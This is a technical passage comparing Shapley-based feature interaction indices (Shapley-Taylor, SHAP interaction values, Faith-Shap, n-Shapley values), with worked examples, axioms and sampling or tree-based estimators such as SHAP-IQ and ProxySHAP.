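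Lundstrom and Razaviyayn extend the idea of a pure interaction to functions of continuous inputs. A synergy function of a set S depends on exactly the features in S and is zero whenever any of them is at its baseline value. They prove that every such function of continuous inputs can be written as a sum of synergy functions in only one way. For a + bx₁² + c·sin x₂ + dx₁x₂² with a baseline of zeros, the synergy functions are the four terms of the formula. The value of S's synergy function at a given input is the Möbius coefficient of S for that input.

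This decomposition is the only method of order n that satisfies four conditions. The first is efficiency, and the second is that a feature the model ignores has no interactions. The third is the baseline test for order n, which requires the term for S to be zero if the output stays constant when only the features in S change from their baseline values. The fourth is a weak form of linearity, which requires that adding a function whose own term for S is zero doesn't change the term for S. The proof doesn't use symmetry. So at the highest order, the method is uniquely determined for continuous inputs, as it is for present-or-absent features.

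An index of order below n needs a rule for dividing larger interactions among smaller groups of features. When each feature can only be present or absent, the features in a pure interaction are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares. In the synergy function x₁²x₂x₃, feature 1 has a different role from the other two, so symmetry doesn't fully determine the shares. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's Sum of Powers method is top-distributing, like Shapley-Taylor, but takes the exponents into account. At order 2, it gives 3/8 of x₁²x₂x₃ to each pair that contains feature 1 and 1/4 to the pair of features 2 and 3, while Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/3. For x₁ + x₁x₂², the two methods give the same main effects and pair term because the only interaction is between two features and doesn't need to be divided.

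Both methods satisfy the continuous versions of all five axioms, so the interaction distribution axiom does not guarantee uniqueness here. To obtain it, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add a continuity condition, which requires that, for a function with a convergent Taylor series, the terms for its successive Taylor polynomials approach the terms for the function. Together with linearity, this means that how a method divides products of powers, such as x₁²x₂x₃, determines how it divides all such functions. Sum of Powers and Integrated Hessians are each unique only after one has specified a rule for dividing every product of powers, and the theorem does not determine which rule to use.

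Methods based on derivatives also apply to fewer functions. Integrated Gradients is undefined for max(x₁, x₂) when the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1), because the function has no derivative along the straight line between them. The Shapley-Taylor index needs only the outputs at the four corners, 0, 1, 1 and 1, and gives main effects of 1 and a pair term of −1. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out that a smooth function can approximate each unit of a ReLU network as closely as desired.

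They think there is probably no single best method, and recommend choosing one by purpose. A top-distributing method may suit a search for strong interactions among exactly k features, while a recursive method may be better for showing interactions of every size up to k.

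## Comparison with SHAP interaction values and Faith-Shap

If an order-2 index satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency, a feature's main effect plus half of its pair terms is its Shapley value. The pair terms of such an index therefore determine its main effects:

M(i) = φ(i) − ½ · Σ I(i, j), summed over all other features j.

The Shapley-Taylor index, SHAP interaction values and Faith-Shap all satisfy the four axioms, and their pair terms are weighted averages of the same mixed differences. At order 2, the three methods differ only in the weight they give to each context. The Shapley-Taylor index is the only one whose main effect always equals F({i}) − F(∅).

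### The Shapley interaction index and SHAP interaction values

For a pair of features, the Shapley interaction index of Grabisch and Roubens is

I(i, j) = Σ t! (n − t − 2)! / (n − 1)! · δᵢⱼF(T),

where the sum runs over all contexts T that contain neither feature, and t is the size of T.

The index has no main effects to go with its pair terms. SHAP interaction values, which Scott Lundberg and colleagues introduced for tree models, keep the pair terms and add main effects. The formula above sets each main effect to what remains of the Shapley value, so all the terms sum to F(N) − F(∅). The SHAP software splits each pair term equally between entries (i, j) and (j, i), so these entries need doubling before comparison with the values here.

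In the worked example, F = 2x₁ + x₂ + 3x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ + 6x₁x₂x₃, the two splits are as follows.

| | M(1) | M(2) | M(3) | I(1, 2) | I(1, 3) | I(2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| SHAP interaction values | 1 | 0 | −1 | 6 | 2 | 3 |

Feature 3 has a SHAP main effect of −1, although adding it to the baseline leaves the output at 0. The three-way interaction of 6 adds 3 to each SHAP pair term, whereas it adds 2 to each Shapley-Taylor pair term. The three SHAP pair terms therefore increase by 9 in total, and each of the three main effects falls by 1 to bring the sum back to 6.

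The n-Shapley values of Bordt and von Luxburg, also known as k-SII, extend this construction to higher orders. Heidari and Rabusseau (2026), in *TN-SHAP-G*, a method for explaining predictions on graphs such as molecules, compute only the Shapley interaction index, because the k-SII scores follow directly from it. At order 3 the conversion works like this:

- A triple's term is its Shapley interaction index.
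- A pair's term is its Shapley interaction index, minus half the sum of the indices of the triples that contain it.
- A feature's main effect is its Shapley value, minus half the sum of the indices of its pairs, plus a sixth of the sum of the indices of its triples.

For a pure interaction of four features with constant 1, the order-2 n-Shapley values, which are the SHAP interaction values, have main effects of −1/4 and pair terms of 1/3. At order 3 the main effects are 0, the pair terms −1/6 and the triple terms 1/2. At order 4 the term for the full set is 1 and all others are 0. A pair term can therefore change sign when the order increases by one. No Shapley-Taylor term for the same function is negative at any order.

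### Faith-Shap

Faith-Shap treats an explanation as a simplified model of F. An order-2 explanation predicts the output for a set S by adding F(∅), the main effects of the features in S, and the pair terms inside S. Faith-Shap chooses the terms that minimise

Σ μ(S) · [F(S) − prediction for S]², with μ(S) proportional to 1 / [C(n, s) · s(n − s)],

where s is the size of S. The sum leaves out the empty set and the full set N, for which the prediction must be exact. Exactness at N gives efficiency.

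KernelSHAP relies on the fact that this regression returns the Shapley values when it includes only main effects. Tsai and colleagues built on this fact to handle pairs and larger sets. They proved that, among the indices that fit F by such a regression with any choice of weights, only the one with the weights above satisfies the four axioms.

These weights are far from equal. With 13 features, a set of one feature gets 462 times the weight of a set of six, although there are 132 times as many sets of six. A good weighted fit therefore mainly requires fitting individual sets that are very small or nearly complete.

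The pair terms are again averages of mixed differences:

I(i, j) = Σ 6 (t + 1)! (n − t − 1)! / (n + 1)! · δᵢⱼF(T).

Fumagalli and colleagues note that nobody has found a simple formula of this kind for the lower-order terms. Order 2 doesn't need one, because the main effects can be computed from the Shapley values and the pair terms.

### Three ways to weight the contexts

For each index, the pair term is an integral along the diagonal of Owen's multilinear extension f:

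I(i, j) = ∫ w(p) · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (p, …, p) dp, for p from 0 to 1.

The table gives w(p) for each index, and the total weight on each context size when there are four features.

| Index | w(p) | Size 0 | Size 1 | Size 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 2(1 − p) | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| SHAP interaction values | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Faith-Shap | 6p(1 − p) | 3/10 | 2/5 | 3/10 |

All three functions are densities of random arrival times. The Shapley-Taylor weight is the density of the earlier of two random times. For SHAP interaction values, the weight is the density of the fused pair's single arrival time, which is uniform. The Faith-Shap weight is the density of the middle of three random times, so it is largest for contexts of intermediate size.

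When there are many features, contexts that contain fewer than a tenth of the other features get 19% of a pair's weight in Shapley-Taylor, 10% in SHAP interaction values and 3% in Faith-Shap. Faith-Shap therefore gives little weight to the nearly empty and nearly full contexts where Deng and colleagues found the strongest interactions.

For a pure interaction of four features with constant 1, the second derivative on the diagonal is p², and the three integrals give the pair terms below.

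| Index | Main effect | Pair term | Sum of the six pair terms | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/6 | 1 | 1/4 |
| SHAP interaction values | −1/4 | 1/3 | 2 | 1/4 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/5 | 3/10 | 9/5 | 1/4 |

The Shapley values agree in every row, because a main effect plus half of three pair terms is always 1/4.

For a pure interaction of t features, where t is at least 2, each pair term is 2/(t(t − 1)) under Shapley-Taylor, 1/(t − 1) under SHAP interaction values and 6/(t(t + 1)) under Faith-Shap. At t = 2 all three equal 1 and the main effects are 0, so the indices agree on every function that has no interaction beyond pairs. At t = 3 the pair terms are 1/3, 1/2 and 1/2, respectively. SHAP interaction values and Faith-Shap therefore coincide on every function of three features and can differ only when there are four or more.

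The methods also differ in how the sum of the pair terms changes with t, the number of features in the interaction. With Shapley-Taylor, the sum stays at 1. With SHAP interaction values, it is t/2. For 13 features that is 6.5, so the main effects have to sum to −5.5. With Faith-Shap, the sum is 2.6 for 13 features and never exceeds 3.

The excess in SHAP interaction values comes from counting the same interaction for several pairs. In the Shapley-Taylor process, each ordering credits the whole interaction to one pair, the last two members to arrive. The Shapley interaction index instead uses a separate set of orderings for each pair, with the pair fused into one player. An interaction among t players then has t − 1 members, and the fused player receives full credit when it arrives last among them, which happens in a fraction 1/(t − 1) of the orderings. Other pairs can also receive full credit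 for the same interaction in their own orderings.

### The case against the older index

Dhamdhere and colleagues argue against the Shapley interaction index with two examples. The first is a sum with a three-way product added:

F = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃.

The expected result is main effects of 1 and an interaction of c divided equally among the three pairs. Shapley-Taylor gives this result, with pair terms of c/3. The older Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2, for a total of 3c/2.

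They then define main effects for the older index in the same way as SHAP interaction values do, and print the result as 1 − c/3. Their own definition gives a different number. Each feature has a Shapley value of 1 + c/3 and belongs to two pairs, so its main effect is

1 + c/3 − ½ · (c/2 + c/2) = 1 − c/6.

The sum of all the terms confirms this. Three main effects of 1 − c/6 and three pair terms of c/2 sum to 3 + c, which is F(N). With the printed main effect, the sum would be 3 + c/2. The main effect is therefore negative only when c is above 6, not from c = 3 as printed.

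The objection still holds after the correction. At c = 9, each feature raises the output by 1 when added to the baseline, but its main effect is −0.5. Faith-Shap gives the same values because there are only three features. The next table shows what each explanation predicts for sets of each size.

| Features present | none | one | two | three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1 | 5 | 12 |
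| SHAP interaction values, Faith-Shap | 0 | −0.5 | 3.5 | 12 |

Shapley-Taylor is exact for single features and wrong by 3 for pairs. SHAP interaction values and Faith-Shap are wrong by 1.5 for both, which halves the total squared error over the six sets but makes the main effect negative. Neither explanation describes F well, because most of the output comes from an interaction that an order-2 explanation has no term for.

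The other example is the majority vote of three features. Shapley-Taylor gives main effects of 0 and pair terms of 1/3, while SHAP interaction values and Faith-Shap give main effects of 1/3 and pair terms of 0. Dhamdhere and colleagues find it unexpected that the older index assigns no interaction to pairs.

Shapley-Taylor gives unequal weights to the pair's two mixed differences, 1 and −1, but SHAP interaction values and Faith-Shap weight them equally, so they cancel. The recursive axiom sets the pair term to the change that feature 2's presence makes in feature 1's Shapley value, which is also 0. If feature 2 is always present, either of the other two features completes a majority, and feature 1 has a Shapley value of 1/2. If feature 2 is always absent, the vote needs both of the others, and feature 1's Shapley value is again 1/2. A pair term of 0 therefore correctly measures how much feature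 2 changes feature 1's Shapley value, but it does not mean that the features act independently.

Dhamdhere and colleagues also object to the older index's values for larger sets. The three-way index of this vote is −2, which they call non-intuitive, and the sum of the indices over all subsets alternates in sign and grows without limit as the number of features increases. Part of this comes from the function. In votes of 3, 5 and 7 features, the Möbius coefficient of the full set is −2, 6 and −20, and Shapley-Taylor at full order gives the same numbers. But its lower-order terms bring the total back to 1, as those of n-Shapley values do. The objection applies to adding up the older index as if it were efficient, which Grabisch and Roubens never claimed it was.

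### What each index uses when the features are interchangeable

In a majority vote, only the number of features present matters. Write Fₛ for the output when s features are present. For any function of this type, the pair terms reduce to short formulas:

- Shapley-Taylor: [(Fₙ − F₀) − n(F₁ − F₀)] / C(n, 2)
- SHAP interaction values: [(Fₙ − Fₙ₋₁) − (F₁ − F₀)] / (n − 1)
- Faith-Shap: 12/(n(n + 1)) · [(F₀ + Fₙ)/2 − mean of F₁, …, Fₙ₋₁]

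The Shapley-Taylor formula follows from efficiency, since what remains after subtracting the main effects is divided equally among the pairs. SHAP interaction values give every context size equal weight, so the mixed differences telescope to leave only the first and last contributions. Applying summation by parts to the weighted mixed differences in Faith-Shap gives its formula.

Shapley-Taylor therefore uses three of the n + 1 outputs, SHAP interaction values use four, and Faith-Shap uses all of them. As a result, only Faith-Shap gives different interaction values for two voting rules on 13 features, one that needs 2 votes and one that needs 12.

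| Index | 2 votes: main effect | 2 votes: pair term | 12 votes: main effect | 12 votes: pair term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.013 | 0 | 0.013 |
| SHAP interaction values | 0.077 | 0 | 0.077 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.242 | −0.027 | −0.088 | 0.027 |

Most features are substitutes for one another under the first voting rule, while nearly all of them must be present together under the second. Shapley-Taylor and SHAP interaction values each give the same explanation for both rules, but Faith-Shap gives negative pair terms for the first and positive ones for the second. However, Faith-Shap's main effects under the second rule are negative, even though adding a feature never lowers the output of a vote.

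### The Faith-Shap reply

Tsai and colleagues answer with a game for 11 people who work on a task. The task needs at least two people. Each person contributes 1, and every pair reduces the total by r because the two may fail to cooperate:

F(S) = 0 if S has at most one member, and |S| − r·C(|S|, 2) otherwise.

They argue that a person's individual effect should be about 1 and a pair's interaction about −r. The indices give the following values.

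| Index | r = 0.1: main effect | r = 0.1: pair term | r = 0.2: main effect | r = 0.2: pair term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| SHAP interaction values | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 | 0.95 | −0.191 |

(Tsai and colleagues list the plain Shapley values, 0.5 and 0, as the single-player terms of the older index. The table has the SHAP main effects instead.)

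At r = 0.1, Shapley-Taylor gives people who get in each other's way a positive interaction. At r = 0.2, it gives zero everywhere, although any group of 2 to 10 people produces something. This is because Shapley-Taylor uses only the outputs F₀, F₁ and F₁₁, which are all zero.

The special rule for single players causes the whole discrepancy. Without it, a person working alone would produce 1, and F would be a sum of individual contributions and pair penalties. Every index would then return 1 and −r exactly. The special rule subtracts a function that is 1 for groups of one and 0 for all others. By linearity, we can split this function separately and subtract the result:

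| Index | Main effect of the special rule | Pair term of the special rule |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | −1 | +0.2 |
| SHAP interaction values | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Faith-Shap | −0.045 | +0.009 |

The rule changes 11 of the game's 2,048 values. Shapley-Taylor takes its main effects from those 11 values, so each main effect falls from 1 to 0. Because of efficiency, the 55 pair terms must make up the lost 11 units, so each rises by 0.2. For any r below 0.2, this turns a negative interaction positive.

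We can check the Faith-Shap correction by hand. The players are interchangeable and the prediction for all 11 must be exact, so the regression has one free parameter, the main effect m of the function that is 1 for groups of one. Its prediction for a group of s players is m·s(11 − s)/10, and minimising the weighted error gives m = 10/220, or 0.045. The main effect is this small even though groups of one carry 19% of the regression's total weight, because a quadratic in s that also has to fit nine other sizes cannot change sharply enough to match the value at one size.

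In discussing computation, Tsai and colleagues say this game has no interactions beyond pairs. That is true only without the special rule, which gives every set of t players with t above 2 a coefficient of t or −t. If the game had no such interactions, the three indices would agree on it. The interactions among three or more players also make Shapley-Taylor unstable here. At r = 0.1, its pair terms change from 0.1 to 1.9 when the order increases from 2 to 3.

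How well each order-2 explanation predicts the game at r = 0.1 is clear from a few group sizes.

| People present | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 1.9 | 4 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| SHAP interaction values | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | 1.82 | 3.86 | 5.45 | 5.5 |

Faith-Shap's predictions are close for every group except a person working alone, for whom it predicts 0.95 instead of 0. Shapley-Taylor gives the correct value for a person working alone but is far off for groups of two or five.

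Tsai and colleagues' other example favours Faith-Shap less clearly. Eleven family members can each run a wind turbine that earns 3 units, and x turbines cost x + 2·ln(x + 1) to build. A single member pays nothing because the family already owns one turbine. Each further turbine costs less than the one before, so they expect a positive interaction. Faith-Shap gives a main effect of 1.20 and a pair term of 0.07, while Shapley-Taylor gives 3 and −0.29. But a single member earns 3 and two members together earn only 1.8, because two members have to pay for both turbines. The interaction between the first two members is therefore strongly negative, which Tsai and colleagues overlook when they expect a positive one.

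### A feature's effect alone, or a fit everywhere

The examples reflect a disagreement about the interaction distribution axiom, which keeps larger interactions out of the main effects. Tsai and colleagues object that it "inordinately favors" the top-order terms. At order 2 these are the pair terms, which have to absorb everything the main effects leave out, even though they can't describe it. They also consider the axiom less natural than the original four. On their conference poster, they write that the older index's recursive axiom "has almost no physical meaning". That is too harsh, since the axiom makes a clear enough comparison between a feature's Shapley value with and without another feature.

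In the published version of their paper, Dhamdhere and colleagues explained that an extra condition is needed because single features and pairs are not orthogonal. A set that contains a pair also contains both its members, so an output could be assigned to either the pair or its members. Their axiom assigns it to the pair, and they accept that stopping at pairs leaves the pair terms mixed.

Faith-Shap also needs an extra condition, that its terms solve a weighted regression. Whether this is more natural than the interaction distribution axiom depends on what the explanation is for. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, argues that asking which of two methods is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. For these three indices, that preference can be expressed as a choice of which question the explanation should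 answer.

The Shapley-Taylor main effect measures what a feature does when it is added to the baseline alone. In the 11-person game, a feature added alone does nothing, so 0 is correct. Tsai and colleagues reject 0 because they want an individual effect to reflect larger groups, which is a different quantity. The index is weaker in its pair terms, which divide up the rest of the prediction. As the game shows, these terms can have the wrong sign for almost every context when the first feature to arrive behaves unlike the later ones. This is a realistic danger for models where a single word or pixel does little by itself.

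Faith-Shap fits main effects and pair terms together to best reproduce the model's output over all subsets of features. It is the better choice for predicting the output when several features are missing. But because its terms are fitted jointly, reading one of them as the effect of a feature can mislead. For example, the person who produces nothing alone has a main effect of 0.95.

The pair terms in SHAP interaction values measure how much one feature changes another's Shapley value. The main effect is what remains of a feature's Shapley value after subtracting its pair terms. It matches the feature's effect alone when there are no interactions beyond pairs, but otherwise has no simple meaning.

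Requiring efficiency limits how closely an index can fit the game. Tsai and colleagues also define Faith-Banzhaf, which weights every subset equally and doesn't have to be exact for the empty or full set. In the 11-person game at r = 0.1, it gives a main effect of 1.08 and a pair term of −0.113. It predicts −0.24 for the empty set and about 5.4 for the full set, where the true outputs are 0 and 5.5. Most users of attributions would expect the terms to add up to the prediction being explained, so efficiency seems worth the small loss of fit here.

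Computing F({i}) − F(∅) for all n features takes n + 1 values of F in total, so an analyst can report it in a separate column next to a Faith-Shap explanation. It should not replace Faith-Shap's own main effects in the sum, because Faith-Shap's pair terms add up correctly only with those. A large gap between the two columns of main effects reveals interactions among three or more features.

### Separating standalone from interaction effects

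Recent work returns to the effect of a feature alone by a different route. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, compares two changes in a model's output. The standalone effect is the change when feature i takes its actual value and all other features come from a row of background data. The in-context effect is the change when i takes its actual value and all the others already have theirs. Averaged over background rows, these are

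F({i}) − F(∅) and F(N) − F(N∖i),

with marginal averaging for absent features. The standalone effect is therefore the Shapley-Taylor main effect. Oh defines the interaction effect as the in-context effect minus the standalone effect, which is the mixed difference between i and all the other features taken as one block.

This split does not satisfy efficiency. For a pure interaction of four features with constant 1, each feature has a standalone effect of 0 and an interaction effect of 1, so the four in-context effects sum to 4 instead of 1. The advantage is that both parts are differences between outputs, which anyone can check, and neither depends on a rule for dividing an interaction among its features.

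In a random forest that predicted medical insurance charges, Oh found that smoking had the largest in-context effect, averaging $8,207 in size over the test cases. Its standalone effect averaged $7,776. Although these averages are close, smoking's effect depended heavily on other features. The interaction effect averaged +$7,198 for smokers with a body-mass index of at least 30 and −$8,804 for smokers with a lower index, so the standalone effect alone would poorly describe what smoking contributed for either group.

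Oh also shows what a pair term does not determine. Suppose two inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and count as high above 0.5. One model returns 1 if at least one input is high, and another returns 1 only if both are.

| Model and input | F(∅) | F({1}) | F({2}) | F({1, 2}) | M(1) | M(2) | Pair term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either input high; both are | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
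| Both inputs high; only the first is | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

In the first case, feature 1 is redundant because feature 2 already produces the output. In the second, the low value of feature 2 removes feature 1's effect. Feature 1 has the same main effect and the same pair term in both cases. The three indices agree when there are only two features, so switching between them doesn't distinguish the cases. A reader can tell the cases apart only by also checking the main effect of feature 2.

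Oh labels each feature as inactive, standalone, amplified, redundant, gated (switched off) or reversed. The labels depend on the feature's standalone effect, its effect in context, and the effect of all the other features without it. On models fitted to synthetic data with known mechanisms, the labels were right in 86% to 88% of cases. A rule that used only a feature's main effect and pair term from k-SII was right in about half of cases, and never distinguished redundant features from gated ones. Adding the sign of the partner's main effect raised its accuracy to between 91% and 94%, so the order-2 explanation did contain the necessary information, spread across several terms.

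In the same experiments, Oh also tried the Shapley value in place of the in-context effect, using SHAP interaction values for tree models. The labels then caught only 40% of reversals, where a feature that raises the output on its own lowers it in context. A Shapley value includes only half of each pair term, so it can be positive when the in-context effect is negative. For the function 2x₁ − 3x₁x₂ at the input (1, 0.82), with both features averaging 0.5, feature 1 has a main effect of 0.25 and a pair term of −0.48. Its Shapley value is 0.01, while its in-context effect is −0.23. When Oh added the whole pair term to the main effect, with k-SII, the labels caught every reversal.

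## Computing the index

Evaluating F takes most of the computation in an explanation, because each value requires at least one run of the model. The main effects use only F(∅) and the n values F({i}), so they take n + 1 evaluations. An exact term for a single pair takes 2ⁿ evaluations, because its formula runs over every context and the mixed differences together use each value of F exactly once. The same values can then be reused for all the other pairs.

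| Features | Main effects | One random ordering | All subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 14 | 92 | 8,192 |
| 15 | 16 | 121 | 32,768 |
| 17 | 18 | 154 | 131,072 |
| 30 | 31 | 466 | 1,073,741,824 |

Marginal averaging multiplies these counts by the number of rows of background data, because each value of F takes one model run per row. With 50 rows, the exact pair terms for 13 features take 409,600 runs, which is feasible for a fast model. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* includes some experiments that evaluated every subset of up to 25 features, about 34 million subsets at the largest size. At 30 features, there are more than a billion subsets, and estimation is usually necessary.

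### Sampling orderings

Since a pair term is an average over all orderings, we can estimate it by averaging over a random sample of them. Dhamdhere and colleagues suggested this as a fast approximation. It works as follows:

1. Evaluate F(∅) and F({i}) for every feature. This gives the exact main effects.
2. Draw a random ordering of the features.
3. For each pair i and j, take the set P of features that come before both, and compute F(P∪ij) − F(P∪i) − F(P∪j) + F(P).
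4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and average the results for each pair.

Step 3 seems to need four evaluations per pair, or 420 for the 105 pairs of 15 features, but most of these are repeats. Suppose i arrives before j and P contains the first p features. Then P∪i contains the first p + 1 features, and the other two sets are P and P∪i with j added. Every set in step 3 is therefore an initial stretch of the ordering, with at most one later feature added. There are n − p ways to add one feature to the first p. Summing over p from 0 to n − 1 gives n(n + 1)/2 sets, and the empty set makes

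n(n + 1)/2 + 1

evaluations per ordering, which is 121 for 15 features. The empty set, the single features and the full set recur in every ordering, so each ordering after the first needs at most 104 new values.

The estimates satisfy efficiency for any number of sampled orderings, because the mixed differences in each ordering sum to exactly the part of the total that the main effects don't account for. If the function has no interactions beyond pairs, a single ordering gives the exact pair terms.

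For other functions, the error depends on how much the mixed differences vary between orderings. In the worked example, F = 2x₁ + x₂ + 3x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ + 6x₁x₂x₃, the mixed difference for features 1 and 2 is 3 in two thirds of orderings and 9 in the rest. These values have a mean of 5, which is the true index, and a standard deviation of 2.8, so an average over 100 sampled orderings has a standard error of 0.28. Halving that error takes four times as many orderings.

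### Choosing influential features first

Dhamdhere and colleagues used a different shortcut in their experiments. The exact formula was feasible for their house-price model, but film reviews and reading-comprehension passages have too many words for it. For these, they ranked the words with Integrated Gradients, kept a few influential ones, and applied the exact formula to those. With ten words, the formula needs 1,024 evaluations, regardless of the length of the text.

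This saves a lot of computation, but ranking features by their individual scores can discard features whose interactions cancel. In the earlier example x₁x₂ − x₁x₃, feature 1 scores 0 under both Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value. If we keep only the two features with the largest scores, we drop feature 1 and lose both interactions.

The result also depends on whether we hold the discarded features absent or present. In the worked example, the Shapley values are 5, 4.5 and 1.5, so we would keep features 1 and 2. Their pair term is 3 if feature 3 stays absent and 9 if it stays present, compared with 5 in the index for all three features. The shortcut computes the exact index of a smaller game, which may differ from the original game's index however precisely we compute it. It is useful to compute it both ways, since a large difference shows that the discarded features affect the interactions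 among the ones we kept.

### An early comparison of costs

Tsai and colleagues measured how many evaluations it took to estimate three indices. They explained a language model that classified 15-word film reviews and a boosted tree model trained on bank-marketing data with 17 features. For each input, they evaluated every subset to get the exact values. They then counted the evaluations each estimator needed to bring the average squared error of the pair terms below 0.001.

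| Index | Estimator | Film reviews | Bank data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | random orderings | 2,781 | 7,368 |
| Shapley interaction index | random orderings | 3,960 | 10,422 |
| Faith-Shap | regression | 887 | 894 |

Tsai and colleagues compared each index with its own exact values, so the table measures how hard each index was to estimate, not how well it describes the model. The comparison also varies both the index and the estimator. The regression for Faith-Shap included a penalty that favours explanations with few nonzero terms, which helps when only a few interactions are strong. The Shapley interaction index is at a disadvantage because an ordering gives information only about pairs of features that arrive consecutively, which is 14 of the 105 pairs when there are 15 features.

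The target squared error of 0.001 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.03 in the predicted probability that a review is positive. If a review's 105 pair terms summed to 1, they would average less than 0.01. Estimates with an error of 0.03 can therefore identify a few strong interactions but are too imprecise to measure an ordinary one.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest because later estimators get more information from each evaluation, and for some kinds of model the index can now be computed exactly without evaluating every subset.

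### Using each evaluation for every pair

One ordering of 15 features takes 121 evaluations and gives each pair a single mixed difference. SHAP-IQ, which Fumagalli and colleagues published in 2023, uses each evaluation to update every pair term. The method rearranges the closed form into a sum over subsets instead of contexts:

I(i, j) = Σ ± (2/n) · F(S) / C(n − 1, t).

The sum runs over all subsets S, and t is the number of features in S other than i and j. The sign is positive if S contains both i and j or neither, and negative if it contains just one. In the worked example, F({1, 2}) = 6 has a weight of 2/3 in the term for features 1 and 2, and a weight of −1/3 in each of the other two pair terms.

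The estimator subtracts F(∅) from every value so that a large constant output doesn't add noise. It evaluates every subset of the smallest and largest sizes, working towards the middle sizes as far as the budget allows, then randomly samples subsets of the remaining sizes. It multiplies each sampled value by its weight, divides by the probability of drawing that subset, and averages the results. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the estimates are correct on average and converge to the exact terms as the sample grows.

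SHAP-IQ's estimates also provably preserve efficiency. The three weights of F({1, 2}) sum to zero, as do the weights of every other subset with at least two features but not all of them. The values of F on these subsets therefore affect how credit is divided among pairs, but not the pairs' total. That total depends only on the empty set, the single features and the full set, which SHAP-IQ always evaluates.

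The disadvantage of using single values of F is that they usually vary more than mixed differences do. For a purely additive model, one ordering gives exactly zero for every pair term, while SHAP-IQ's estimates are zero only on average. Their variance grows with the square of the model's outputs.

In practice, the gain from reusing values often outweighs this. Fumagalli and colleagues estimated order-3 Shapley-Taylor terms for a language model on 14-word film reviews, and SHAP-IQ was clearly more accurate than sampling orderings with the same number of evaluations. It was also more accurate at order 2 on synthetic functions of 30 features, each function a sum of 50 pure interactions. The index therefore probably needs fewer evaluations today than the 2,781 in the earlier comparison. For Faith-Shap, regression was more accurate than SHAP-IQ on the language model but less accurate on the synthetic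 functions, and Fumagalli and colleagues conclude that no estimator is best in every case.

### Reading the index off a tree model

If large outputs make SHAP-IQ noisy, it helps to subtract a good approximation of F before sampling. ProxySHAP, the method that *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* introduced in May 2026, does this with a second model:

1. Sample subsets of the features and evaluate F on each.
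2. Train a boosted tree model to predict F(S) from a list of which features are in S.
3. Compute the exact index of the tree model from its leaves.
4. If a correction is worthwhile, take the residual (F minus the tree model's prediction) on the same subsets, estimate its index with SHAP-IQ's formula, and add the result.

Step 4 works because the index is linear. The index of F is the index of the tree model plus the index of the residual.

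Step 3 is possible because each leaf is a simple function. The path to a leaf requires some features to be present and others to be absent. Let r be the number that must be present, ℓ the number that must be absent, and c the leaf's output. For a pair of features that are both on the path, let u be the number of them that must be absent. Written with factorials, the leaf's contribution to their Shapley-Taylor pair term is

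(−1)ᵘ · 2c · (r + u − 2)! (ℓ − u + 1)! / (r + ℓ)!

A leaf contributes only to pairs in which it has a condition on both features. For example, a leaf that requires features 1 and 2 to be present and feature 3 to be absent adds 2c/3 to the term for features 1 and 2, and −c/3 to the term for each pair that includes feature 3. With three features, only the subset {1, 2} reaches this leaf, so 2/3 and −1/3 are also the weights of F({1, 2}) in SHAP-IQ. Adding up the contributions of all leaves takes time proportional to the size of the trees, regardless of the number of subsets.

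When the model is a collection of trees, the formula gives the exact index without sampling. For a given leaf and a given baseline or background row, a feature must be present if only its actual value passes the path's tests on that feature, and absent if only its baseline value passes. If both values pass, the feature drops out, and if neither does, no subset reaches the leaf. Applying the formula to every leaf and averaging over the background rows gives the exact pair terms for marginal averaging, so an exact explanation of a forest with 30 features doesn't require a billion evaluations. The paper compares its algorithm with three earlier ones for trees, none of which can compute the Shapley-Taylor index.

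The benchmarks cover 54 datasets of tables, images, text, molecules, image–text pairs and synthetic functions, with up to 1,776 features. For most datasets, the researchers explained 30 inputs and compared the estimates with exact values. ProxySHAP usually had the lowest error, with either few or many model evaluations. KernelSHAP-IQ, a regression method for the older Shapley interaction index, sometimes had lower error on datasets with about 30 features when it used many evaluations.

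However, these benchmark results cover only Shapley interactions and Banzhaf interactions (which give every context the same weight). The paper derives the formula for the Shapley-Taylor index but reports no benchmarks for it. There is good reason to expect similar accuracy, because steps 1 and 2 are the same for every index and only the weights in the later steps change. But the Shapley-Taylor index gives the empty context almost twice as much weight as the Shapley interaction index does, so if the tree model predicts very small subsets badly, the error will affect the Shapley-Taylor terms more. An analyst can check for this by comparing F with the tree model's predictions on all pairs of features, which takes 105 evaluations of F for 15 features.

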